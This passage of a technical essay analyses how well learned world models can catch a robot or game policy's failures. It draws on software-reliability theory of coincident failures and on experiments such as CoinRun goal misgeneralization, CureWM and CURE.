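$$\text{miss rate} = \sum_x w(x)\,\theta_B(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,\theta_A(x)}{E[\theta_A]}.$$

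The weights $w(x)$ describe where the policy's failures occur. In this example, the rare inputs make up 5% of situations but 81% of the policy's failures, so the checker's performance on them largely determines the result. The next table compares four possible checkers for the same policy.

| Checker | Difficulty on common inputs | Difficulty on rare inputs | Average over all inputs | Miss rate |
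|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak points as the policy | 1% | 80% | 5.0% | 65% |
| Accurate except on rare inputs | 0.1% | 30% | 1.6% | 24% |
| Strong on rare inputs | 5% | 1% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Weak elsewhere, strong on rare inputs | 15% | 1% | 14.3% | 3.7% |

If the policy and checker failed independently, the last two columns would be equal. Instead, the checker in the bottom row fails nine times as often as the one in the second row but misses less than a sixth as many of the policy's failures. Knight and Leveson's least reliable program was a real example of this, since it was right on all 71 inputs where version 7 failed. A developer choosing between two world models should therefore prefer the one that is more accurate where the policy is likely to fail, even if it is less accurate on average.

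Differing from the policy does not in itself make a checker valuable. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, shows that if one method has a lower difficulty than another on every input, two versions built by the better method fail together less often, on average, than one version of each. For the same reason, a checker that is less likely to fail on every input is preferable even if its weak points are more like the policy's.

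In real software, two programs can have faults that never make both fail at once. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes pairs of such faults in separately written reactor-protection programs. When wrong, one program always output 1 and the other always output 0. Since the right answer was the same for both, they could never be wrong together. The direction of a world model's errors matters in a similar way. If it errs only by predicting failures that would not happen, it won't miss a real one. Robot world models with an optimism bias make the opposite error, predicting success when the robot would fail.

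Bishop also found that programs can fail together even when their faults are not similar. The programs combined several conditions with a logical OR, which outputs 1 if any of them is 1. An error in one condition has no effect as long as another condition is 1. When all the other conditions are 0, unrelated errors in both programs can affect the output at the same time.

A coin at the end wall can mask faults in the same way. Suppose that the coin is elsewhere in 2% of levels, that the policy misses it in 40% of those, that the reward predictor would hide a miss in 50% of them, and that the two faults are independent within those levels. Over all levels, the policy fails in 0.8% and the predictor would hide a failure in 1%. Multiplying these overall rates gives 0.008%, but both faults occur together in $0.02 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.4\%$ of levels, which is 50 times higher. Moving the coin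 exposes both faults at once, and multiplying the overall rates becomes more misleading as such levels become rarer.

### Adding the shared dataset

Both formulas assume that, in any given situation, the outcome of one development has no bearing on the other. A shared training set breaks this assumption if the developer has yet to collect it and can't be sure what it will contain. Salako analyses influences that reach both developments, such as a common clarification of the specification. With the dataset $D$ as the common influence, his result becomes

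$$P(\text{both fail on } x) = \theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) + \mathrm{Cov}_D\bigl(\theta_A(x;D),\,\theta_B(x;D)\bigr),$$

where $\theta_A(x;D)$ is the policy's difficulty after training on $D$, and $\theta_A(x)$ is its average over the datasets that the developer might collect.

Suppose half of these datasets contain a misleading correlation. In a situation that breaks the correlation, a policy trained on one of those datasets fails with probability 0.8, and a world model trained on the same dataset misses the failure with probability 0.6. If the dataset doesn't contain the correlation, both probabilities are 0.1. Across all the datasets, the average probabilities are 0.45 for the policy and 0.35 for the world model.

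If the two systems learn from datasets collected independently, they fail together with probability $0.45 \times 0.35 \approx 0.158$. If they share one dataset, the probability is

$$\tfrac12(0.8 \times 0.6) + \tfrac12(0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.245.$$

Sharing training data raises the miss rate in this situation from 35% to 54%. The increase comes from uncertainty about the dataset, so it would be zero if every dataset the developer could collect contained the correlation.

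The calculation changes once the dataset exists. If the dataset contains the correlation, a world model trained on it will miss the failure in this situation 60% of the time. Salako makes the same distinction for programmers with similar educations. Before a company chooses its teams, their education is a common source of uncertainty and adds a covariance, but afterwards its effect is already part of each team's difficulty function. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to collect a second dataset should average over possible datasets, while someone judging a finished check should use the difficulties for the actual data.

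Popov and Littlewood found a similar extra term when developers test and correct two programs with the same test suite. If both programs come from the same process, the term is a variance, so sharing a suite can only make joint failures more frequent than using two separate suites of the same kind. But they add that if running tests takes few resources, it may be better to run both suites on both programs, because each program becomes more reliable. A developer who splits one dataset between a policy and a world model faces a similar trade-off, since each system learns from less data.

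### From averages to one policy and one world model

The difficulty functions describe what would happen on average if someone repeated both training runs many times. A developer usually has one policy and one world model, whose miss rate could be much better or worse than the average. Salako gives the formula for a particular pair. Let $\omega_A(x)$ be 1 if this policy fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\omega_B(x)$ be 1 if this world model would hide the failure. Then

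$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\omega_A]\,E[\omega_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_A,\omega_B).$$

Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs, and so never fail together, even if the process that produced them would give independent failures on average. They compare this to a coin landing heads on both of two tosses, which doesn't show that the coin is biased. So the formulas can help a developer decide how to build a checker, but the developer still needs to measure how often the finished pair fails together.

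The result also depends on which situations occur. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it runs in. In the example with equal difficulty functions, raising the share of hard inputs from 5% to 20% increases the miss rate from 65% to 76%, although neither system has changed. A search for faults deliberately uses unusual scenes, such as a familiar table with an unfamiliar toy on it, so the checker's miss rate in the search may differ from its miss rate on the policy's failures in ordinary use. To estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, the developer has to weight each kind of scene by how often it will occur.

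A low miss rate can also stop being accurate once the developer acts on the results. Popov and Littlewood consider developers who compare two versions' outputs and correct every disagreement. If the versions always give the same wrong answer when they fail together, these corrections don't change the joint failure rate.

The same thing can happen to a policy. Suppose it fails in 5% of situations, the check misses 10% of those failures, and the developer repairs only the failures that the check finds. The policy now fails in 0.5% of situations, but the world model misses all the remaining failures, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 100%. A second search with the same model would find nothing and add no evidence that the policy is sound. In practice, retraining also changes the policy's behaviour in other situations, so it may remove some of the missed failures or introduce new ones that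 the model can detect.

### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

In one arrangement, an assessor can multiply two probabilities without measuring how far the failures overlap. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the argument from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults. Its original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and according to Littlewood and colleagues the regulator later accepted one in 1,000. The secondary system does much less and doesn't depend on software, so engineers might plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

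Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. A demand defeats the whole system only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

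The inequality is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A fails. Multiplying $p_A$ by the probability that B is imperfect is valid because imperfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. For someone who already knows $p_A$, learning that B has a fault gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. The failure rates of A and B can't be multiplied in this way, because a demand that is hard for A may also be hard for B.

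In practice assessors are uncertain about both numbers, and their doubts may be connected. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that someone misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability $C$ for such common causes and cautiously assume that the system then always fails:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates of $p_A$ and $p_B$ if there is no common cause. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, which they consider plausible for a well-designed system, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Half of that comes from the common causes. Making both channels better would soon stop helping, because the total can't fall below $C$.

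A large learned world model can't serve as channel B. To be perfect, it would have to reveal every failure of the policy in every situation, and Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in testing invalidates a claim of perfection. Even DreamTrue, one of the better robot world models, showed some real failures as successes. When a checker is known to be imperfect, $p_B = 1$ and the limit is just the policy's own failure rate.

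A simple event check has a better chance. In CoinRun, a few lines of code could read the positions of the character and the coin and raise an alarm if the character has passed the coin without collecting it. For a robot, a rule could raise an alarm whenever the gripper comes within ten centimetres of a person's hand. If a policy fails in 5% of situations and there is a 1% chance that such a check is imperfect, undetected failures occur in at most 0.05% of situations on average. That average combines a 99% chance that the check misses nothing with a 1% chance that it misses some or all of the policy's failures.

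However, the argument covers an event check only if the check receives correct information. For systems with a separate monitor, Littlewood and Rushby add a term for failures in anything the system and monitor share, such as a sensor. In an imagined rollout, the world model supplies all of the check's input, so if the model wrongly shows the character collecting the coin, even a perfect check will raise no alarm. The check's code would also need the positions of objects in generated images, and finding them usually takes another learned network. Event checks can still make the scoring of imagined rollouts more reliable, but the multiplication applies only where the check has trustworthy measurements, such as in the original game, a conventional simulator or a well-instrumented robot trial.

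A checker also has to monitor the right event. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the level in the tanks, but another computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

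### The cost of false alarms

The miss rate and the difficulty functions above leave out false alarms. To include them, a developer needs a second function that gives the probability that the checker predicts a failure where the policy would have succeeded. Littlewood and Rushby likewise assess a monitor's false alarms separately, because a monitor may be perfect at avoiding one kind of error but not the other.

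They give an example where a false alarm was dangerous. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments. The rolls were real, and the monitor worked as specified, but its designers had not expected an aircraft to roll that fast.

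Before deployment, a false alarm usually costs only the time it takes to review a video or repeat the situation in a simulator. Let $m$ be the miss rate, $a$ the share of the policy's successes that the check shows as failures, and $p$ the policy's failure rate. If a missed failure costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_a$, the expected cost per situation is

$$c_m\,p\,m + c_a\,(1-p)\,a.$$

With $p = 5\%$, a check that misses 20% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of successes will miss 10 failures and raise about 10 false alarms in 1,000 situations. A check that misses only 2% of failures but raises false alarms on 30% of successes will miss one failure and raise 285 false alarms. The second check is better if a missed failure is more than about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, which will often be true for a robot that works near people.

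This assumes that reviewers recognize every real failure among the alarms. With the second check, only 49 of the 334 alarms are real, and a reviewer who has watched dozens of objects vanish from a gripper may start to dismiss real failures as glitches too. If reviewers dismiss a fifth of the real failures, the second check's effective miss rate rises from 2% to about 22%, slightly worse than the first check's 20% with no reviewing errors.

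## Making the checker different through its data

A checker is most useful where the policy fails, so its training data should cover situations where the policy is likely to fail. A developer may try to get this coverage by training the world model on "independent" data, which can mean a fresh sample from the same source, data from another source, or data collected to break a particular coincidence.

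### What counts as independent data

A fresh sample helps only with correlations that arose by chance. Suppose six demonstrations show a robot taking a book from under another book, each with a background that is white or blue at random. All six backgrounds will be the same colour about 3% of the time, and a policy could then learn to rely on that colour. Six new demonstrations would all have the same colour as the first six only once in 64 times.

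The coin beside the end wall is a different case because the program that generates the levels always puts it there, so more levels from the same program would contain no exceptions. Even if a source produces exceptions, a fresh sample can miss them. If one trajectory in 10,000 is an exception, a sample of 10,000 will contain none about 37% of the time.

Whether data from another source repeats the coincidence depends on why it arose. Another laboratory's demonstrations will have different backgrounds and lamps, so they would probably break a link between background colour and the way the robot pulls. But they will probably be mostly successes too, because people record demonstrations to show a robot how to do a task. A world model trained on them may also have had no examples of a book falling.

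Only data that someone collected to break a named coincidence is sure to help with it. Suppose that $m$ of $n$ training examples are exceptions, and that on each of them the wrong account of the task adds at least $c$ more to the training loss than the right one. If the two accounts fit everything else equally well, the right one's average loss is lower by at least

$$\frac{m}{n}\,c.$$

The right account now fits the data better, but only for this coincidence. If $m/n$ is small, the difference may also be too small to affect what the model learns.

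For policies, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when the exceptions are too rare to rule out a wrong goal. Returns (total rewards) are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of training levels on which the wrong goal leads to worse results than the right one. A policy that competently pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training that may stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return can therefore end with this policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

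### How many moved coins it takes

In their 2022 experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun policies, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. They then tested each policy on levels with randomly placed coins. The character missed the coin and went to the end of the level far less often when 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, and less often still as that share rose.

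Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. They tested each policy on 1,000 episodes. The policy that always had the coin at the end in training earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was probably collecting most coins by accident. A policy trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Even that range put the coin short of the very end in most of the training levels.

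The 2% figure doesn't apply to every game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had tried shares between 0 and 2% in CoinRun, so they tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in three small maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Mice trained in the ordinary way went to the corner unless about 10% or more of their training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

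They also tested training methods that look for exceptions automatically. An adversary estimates the policy's regret on each level (how far its return falls short of the best possible) and trains it on the levels where regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these tend to be levels with the cheese away from the corner. In the corner game, this method prevented the failure when 1% of the levels were of that kind. When the original source of levels had no exceptions, the adversary prevented the failure only if it could create them by editing levels. In the game with keys and chests, one adversary with a poor estimate of regret did worse than ordinary training.

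The researchers mention world models as one possible source of such levels and assume that their reward is reliable. But a world model trained on the same data as the policy may not generate a misplaced coin, and it may give the reward at the wall.

How many exceptions a world model needs is an open question. It may need fewer than a policy, because a coin that scrolls past untouched affects the prediction of every frame where it is visible, while the policy receives at most one reward per level.

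### Whether to give the data to the policy instead

Levels with misplaced coins would improve the world model, but training the policy on them could remove the fault that the world model is supposed to reveal.

In the earlier example, the policy fails in 5% of situations and the check misses 90% of those failures, so failures go undetected in 4.5% of situations. If training the policy on the new data cuts its failure rate to 1%, undetected failures fall to 0.9%. If training the world model on it instead cuts the miss rate to 20%, they fall to 1%. The results are similar, but the improved policy also has far fewer failures left to repair. Using the data for both may add little, because the new data probably doesn't cover the kinds of failures the policy still has, and the world model may still miss most of those. A developer who can identify a coincidence and has enough data to break it should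 usually fix the policy first.

It can still be useful to keep the data for the checker. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the policy. A small set of exceptions may also be too small to change the policy, as with the mice that still went to the corner when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The same set may be large enough to teach the world model what happens. No published experiment seems to have compared training the policy on such data with training the checker on it. In either case, the developer has to keep some of the data out of training to test the result.

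The case for withholding data from the policy is strongest for recorded failures. A policy that learns by copying demonstrations shouldn't copy a robot dropping a cup, but a world model needs training examples of dropped cups to predict that a cup will fall.

### Making failures from demonstrations

Xu and colleagues designed CureWM to produce such failures for world models that other groups had already trained and released. It takes a successful demonstration and applies the six alterations from MiraBench, at several strengths, to the actions from a chosen moment on. The researchers then execute each altered sequence in a simulator or on a robot to see whether it fails. They add both the failures and the successes to the original training data and continue training the model, without changing its architecture or training objective.

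Executing the actions was important because most of the altered sequences in the main training set still succeeded (580 succeeded and 242 failed). When the researchers labelled every altered sequence as a failure, the model learned to give low values to successful actions too.

The main experiment used Cosmos Policy, a single network that chooses actions, predicts images and estimates the value of the predicted result. The altered sequences came only from LIBERO-Goal, one of four groups of simulated tasks. The researchers added them to 2,000 official training records, which already included 300 failures, and trained a comparison model for equally long on the official records alone. They defined optimism as the share of failing sequences that the model valued above 0.5, and counted a successful sequence valued at 0.5 or less as a false alarm. In each cell below, the comparison model's result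 comes first and CureWM's second.

| Group of tasks | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.5% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.8% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

Before the repair, the model's values separated failures from successes no better than guessing. Afterwards, a check based on these values would miss 30% of the LIBERO-Goal failures instead of 80%, but would raise somewhat more false alarms. The 30% figure comes from the best of four training runs, in which optimism ranged from 30% to 43%. Some of the improvement carried over to LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, even though CureWM had added no altered sequences from those tasks.

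LIBERO-10 has the lowest optimism in the table and the least useful predictions, since the model gives a low value to almost everything. The LIBERO-10 tasks are longer, and the training targets shrink by 1% for every step that remains before success. At that rate, even a guaranteed success has a target below 0.5 if it is more than 69 steps away. This may explain the false alarms, but not why AUROC stayed near 0.5, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

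To test whether ordinary failures of the policy would have worked as well, Xu and colleagues ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 failures. They chose 140 of these and 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same number from each task, and trained one model on each set. Both models also trained on the same successful sequences and official records for the same number of steps. The table shows the average values the two models gave to the 484 failing test sequences and their successful counterparts.

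| Failures added | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Gap | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (official records only) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 | 79.3% |
| 140 fresh policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 | 66.9% |
| 140 altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 | 46.9% |

The fresh failures mostly lowered the model's values for all actions, whereas the altered demonstrations lowered the values of failing actions much more than those of successful ones. This fits the theory that a model needs training examples in which different actions from the same start lead to different outcomes. About half of the fresh failures shared a starting situation with a recorded success, but the actions in the two differed from the first step onward.

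However, the test favours the altered demonstrations, because all the test failures were also demonstrations altered in the same ways and to the same degrees. A developer who checks policies needs the model that better reveals a policy's own failures, and fresh policy failures might be better training data for that. The researchers say their result doesn't show that policy failures are ineffective in general.

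In another experiment, the researchers removed all examples of one type of alteration from the training data, then tested two newly trained models on failures of that type. When weak-grip examples were removed, optimism on one set of 25 weak-grip failures still fell, from 60% to 24% in one model and to 40% in the other. When tilted-wrist examples were removed, optimism on 33 tilted-wrist failures rose from 58% to 70% in both models. A developer therefore can't assume that fixing one blind spot will fix similar ones.

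In a test with a real robot arm, CureWM repaired Ctrl-World, a world model that generates video, for the task of picking up a cup and putting it down. Each prediction was judged by whether its final image was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. When the model had trained only on successes, its predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences looked more like successes, compared with 10 of 30 after CureWM. Three people also watched predictions for 15 of the failing sequences without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they judged that eight of the videos made before the repair showed success, and none of those made after it. Repairing the model on the cup task didn't help it predict failures to pick up a cube.

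All but 53 of the 484 LIBERO-Goal test failures came from demonstrations whose original, successful versions were in the official training data. On the 53 from demonstrations that were new to the models, the comparison model's optimism was only 28%, and CureWM reduced it to 11%. The lower optimism on new demonstrations may be due to the tasks, since the 53 failures come from only three demonstrations. But it would also fit with the model having memorized how familiar demonstrations end. In that case, a world model trained on the policy's own demonstrations would be especially optimistic about them.

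For Cosmos Policy, the repair also improved the predicted values more than the predicted video. In one set of 231 failures, optimism in the values fell from 73% to 28%, while the share of predicted images that looked like success fell only from 56% to 45%. A person watching the video would therefore benefit less than the table of results suggests. The six alterations produce only failures of skill. In the cube task, the arm grasped the wrong object in some failing sequences, but the researchers report no separate results for those.

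Cosmos Policy both acts and predicts, so training it on failures to improve its predictions can make it act worse. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, 5,000 training steps with altered grasping sequences made its predictions more sensitive to changed actions. But its success at opening drawers fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and at closing double doors from 30 to 23. After 20,000 steps, the scores had recovered to 26 and 29. When the model wasn't trained to imitate the failed actions, it scored 20 and 30 after 5,000 steps, so imitation explains only part of the decline. A developer with a separate world model can avoid this problem by training only the world model on the failures.

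### Support weights and missing clips

With CureWM, someone has to choose the alterations. CURE (certify, upweight, rollout and explore), a different method with a similar name, instead estimates from the training data which actions are missing. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) presents CURE for planners, which choose an action by comparing imagined rollouts.

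Let $\pi_b(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy that gathered the data takes action $a$ in scene $x$, and let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the same for the planner. The support weight is

$$\alpha_\pi(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}.$$

If the planner takes an action 40% of the time and the data-gathering policy took it 2% of the time, the weight is 20. A larger weight means the planner relies more on predictions that have little data behind them. A developer could calculate the same weights for a policy under test.

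Support weights can also correct the training. If each clip's loss $\ell$ counts in proportion to its weight, the model learns as if the actions had come from another distribution $\nu$, for example one in which all actions are equally common. For a given scene, the average weighted loss is

$$\sum_{a:\,\pi_b(a \mid x) > 0} \pi_b(a \mid x)\,\frac{\nu(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}\,\ell(x,a) = \sum_{a:\,\pi_b(a \mid x) > 0} \nu(a \mid x)\,\ell(x,a).$$

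Reweighting cancels out the data-gathering policy's preferences, but the sum still has no term for an action that policy never took. Reweighting can also make 20 clips count as much as 400, but they still hold only 20 clips' worth of information. Kim and colleagues therefore cap the weights at $M$ and treat actions whose weights would exceed $M$ as lacking support.

With equal weight on each of $|\mathcal B|$ possible actions, an action $b$ stays within the cap if it makes up at least $1/(|\mathcal B|M)$ of the choices in that scene. The number of missing clips is then

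$$d(x,b) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{n}{M\,|\mathcal B|} - n\,\hat\pi_b(b \mid x)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training clips and $\hat\pi_b$ is the estimate of $\pi_b$. The fraction is the number of clips that the action needs, and the term after it is roughly the number that it has. Suppose there are 10,000 clips, ten possible actions and a cap of 20, so that the required share is 0.5%. An action with a share of 0.2% is missing 30 clips, and one that never occurs is missing 50. The formula requires a share rather than a fixed number of clips, so with a million clips the second figure would be 5,000, which may be far more than the model needs. This matters less in practice, because the researchers use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed budget of new clips.

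They tested the method on several simulated tasks and on real robot video, controlling how often the data-gathering policy departed from its usual action. They scaled regret so that 0 is the best available action and 1 is a random one. In a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, reweighting reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17 when 5% of the clips showed other actions. Shifting the weights further towards the planner's own choices reduced it to 0.14. When only 0.5% of the clips showed other actions, regret stayed between 0.72 and 0.73 whatever the weighting. Reweighting did help at 0.5% in two other tasks, so the share of such clips it needs varies by task. In a task where a robot arm pushes a block, reweighting made decisions worse even when more of the clips showed other actions.

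At the 0.5% level, new data produced the improvement. The researchers compared ways of choosing 300 new clips in the table-top task, where regret started at 0.73.

| How they chose the 300 clips | Regret after retraining |
|---|---|
| Where the formula shows missing support | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| Evenly across all actions | 0.31 |
| The action that the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| Where the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
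| More clips from the data-gathering policy | 0.38 |
| Actions sampled from the planner | 0.41 |

Fresh data from the same source helped a good deal here, unlike in CoinRun, where such data contains no exceptions. But clips aimed at the gaps helped more. Collecting data where the model was uncertain did no better than collecting more from the same source, so a world model's own confidence may be a poor guide to its blind spots. Choosing clips evenly did almost as well as the formula because nearly every action lacked data.

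Before collecting anything, Kim and colleagues calculate a certificate that compares the planner with always taking a given action $b$. It subtracts an allowance for error from the planner's predicted advantage:

$$\text{Cert}_b = E\bigl[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\bigr] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi \rVert.$$

Here $\hat u$ is the predicted usefulness of an action, $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's estimated error, and the last factor grows when the two ways of acting differ on poorly supported actions. In the table-top task, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Picking the 22% with the best image quality instead gave an average regret of 0.49, worse than for the other decisions.

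A planner can choose well without the model predicting every failure correctly, so low regret doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. The weights also target rare actions in known scenes, not scenes that never occur in the data. "Move right" is common throughout CoinRun, so an estimate based on the training levels could give it ample support even in a level with the coin halfway along. Validation clips from the same levels wouldn't reveal the problem either. Support weights can therefore help with falling books, where the data lack an action, but someone still has to think of moving the coin to cover the CoinRun case.

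### Pretraining on broad video

A developer can't name every coincidence in advance, so an appealing option is to start from a model trained on a wide range of video. That training data is independent of the developer's own recordings, and the model may be able to predict how an object looks in motion even if the robot has never handled it.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* gives the best evidence that training the checker on different data can help. Its world model is Veo 2, a general video generator, further trained on a large set of robot recordings. The policies learned from 12 months of expert demonstrations. The tests in unfamiliar scenes used objects that weren't in the policies' training data, including a toy jeep, a blue teacup and a pink kitchen brush. In simulation, the robot reached for a banana instead of the brush. An inherited blind spot could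 have hidden this failure, for example if the world model had redrawn the brush as a familiar object. The world model also correctly predicted that a new object to handle would reduce success the most, followed by a new background, and that extra toys on the table would matter least.

This doesn't prove that the pretraining was responsible, because Choromanski and colleagues didn't compare Veo with a model trained only on robot data. All the policies also did badly with new objects, so it was hard to tell them apart in that condition. And Veo still made errors of its own. In one rollout, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

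Waymo relies on the same idea for driving. Its simulator can begin with a real event and continue with generated camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, further training converts what the model learned from ordinary video into lidar output for Waymo's sensors. This lets it simulate things the fleet has never encountered, such as a flooded residential area or snow on a road lined with palm trees. But ordinary video contains no lidar, so the model presumably learned how lidar behaves from a much narrower set of recordings. Its lidar output for an unusual object, such as an elephant, may therefore be less reliable than its camera images.

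Robot actions pose a similar problem. Web video can show that a cup falls when a hand lets go, but not what a particular motor command does to a particular gripper. The model has to learn that from robot recordings, which contain few failures. Cosmos Policy is a fine-tuned video model, and before its repair it gave high values to about 80% of the failing sequences in LIBERO-Goal. Kim and colleagues tried CURE with a pretrained video generator, CogVideoX-2B. Decisions that passed the certificate had a regret of 0.016, compared with 0.245 for the others, so coverage of the actions still mattered.

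In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) improved a world model's predictions by training it on task outcomes. They built the model on Wan, a pretrained video generator, and ran policies in it on four real tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and placing a test tube. At first, the average correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.602. They then trained the model further, using a separate network that judges whether a task is complete to penalize predictions that disagreed with the real outcome, and the correlation rose to 0.885. That network had learned from real recordings, in which every frame before completion served as an example of an unfinished task. It's hard to tell from a correlation how many failures the model misses, but the improvement suggests that broad video alone hadn't taught it enough about whether these tasks would succeed.

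Broad video has coincidences of its own. People tend to film and share things that worked, or that failed in an entertaining way, so quiet failures such as a lid left slightly loose may be rare. Video of many platform games includes coins in the middle of levels, which should help a model trained on it predict that a misplaced coin will stay where the tester put it. But most players collect the coins they pass, so the model may also predict that the character will take this one. Nobody appears to have tested either effect in a world model used as a checker.

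The policy may have inherited the same biases. In the Veo experiments, Gemini models captioned the video model's training data, edited the starting scenes and filtered the scenarios for the safety tests. The policies under test also belonged to the Gemini Robotics family. If all these models miss the same hazard, a scene that contains it may never enter the test. The overlap is greater in Cosmos Policy, where the policy and the world model are a single network with the same pretraining, robot data and weights.

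## Making the checker different through its architecture or training

A developer who can't get better data can still build the world model differently from the policy, by changing its architecture, its training objective or just its random starting weights. None of this adds evidence about the right answer. On the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the data $D$ equally well, so Bayes' rule gives

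$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid D)}{P(\text{end} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{coin})}{P(D \mid \text{end})} \times \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})} = \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}.$$

The data doesn't change the odds. Training a network isn't literally Bayesian, but the network's inductive bias plays much the same role as the prior odds. A different architecture has a different bias, so the world model may learn that the goal is the coin even if the policy learned that it is the end of the level.

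### Systems that share weights

TD-MPC2, a system for continuous control, comes close to the complete overlap in Cosmos Policy because it trains its dynamics model together with a policy and predictors of reward and value. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested this dynamics model by giving it recorded actions and comparing the latent states it predicted with those the encoder produced from the real observations. On CartPole, where a cart has to swing a pole upright, the match after ten steps was 97% when the system received the true state but only 30% when it received images, although it could still solve the task from images.

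To find out how, they removed everything except the encoder and the dynamics model and planned with those alone. Reward on CartPole dropped sharply, so the other parts had been compensating for the errors in the dynamics. So if a developer tests such a policy inside its own dynamics model, the imagined rollouts may be badly wrong even though the whole system works well in reality.

Two separately trained systems can also share a backbone, a pretrained network that turns images into features. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a world model built on a frozen DINOv2 backbone, using the block-pushing task Push-T. They altered the simulator's physics partway through a run and trained a small classifier to detect the change. Its AUROC from the backbone's features was only 0.60 for a change in friction and 0.62 for a sluggish arm, compared with 0.88 from raw pixels.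 A policy and a world model that both used these features would share this weakness in detecting such changes.

A slippery floor was easier to detect from the features (AUROC 0.77), but the world model still failed to predict how the block would slide. A better backbone might therefore help with friction, but the slippery floor calls for a change to the part of the model that makes predictions.

### Ensembles

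The next step is to train separate networks on the same data. Several networks trained for the same task form an ensemble, and the spread of their predictions is called disagreement. Ensembles are common in offline model-based reinforcement learning, where a policy trains inside a world model learned from a fixed set of recordings. The policy can exploit the model's errors, so researchers want a warning when a prediction is based on little data.

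In *MOReL* (2020), the members start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. If $f_i(s,a)$ is member $i$'s prediction for action $a$ in state $s$, the disagreement is

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert.$$

When this exceeds a threshold, the method treats the state and action as unknown and ends the rollout with a penalty. *MOPO* (2020) instead subtracts an uncertainty estimate $u$ from the predicted reward, so that the policy learns from

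$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Someone checking a finished policy could use disagreement similarly, by treating rollouts with high disagreement as inconclusive rather than as passes.

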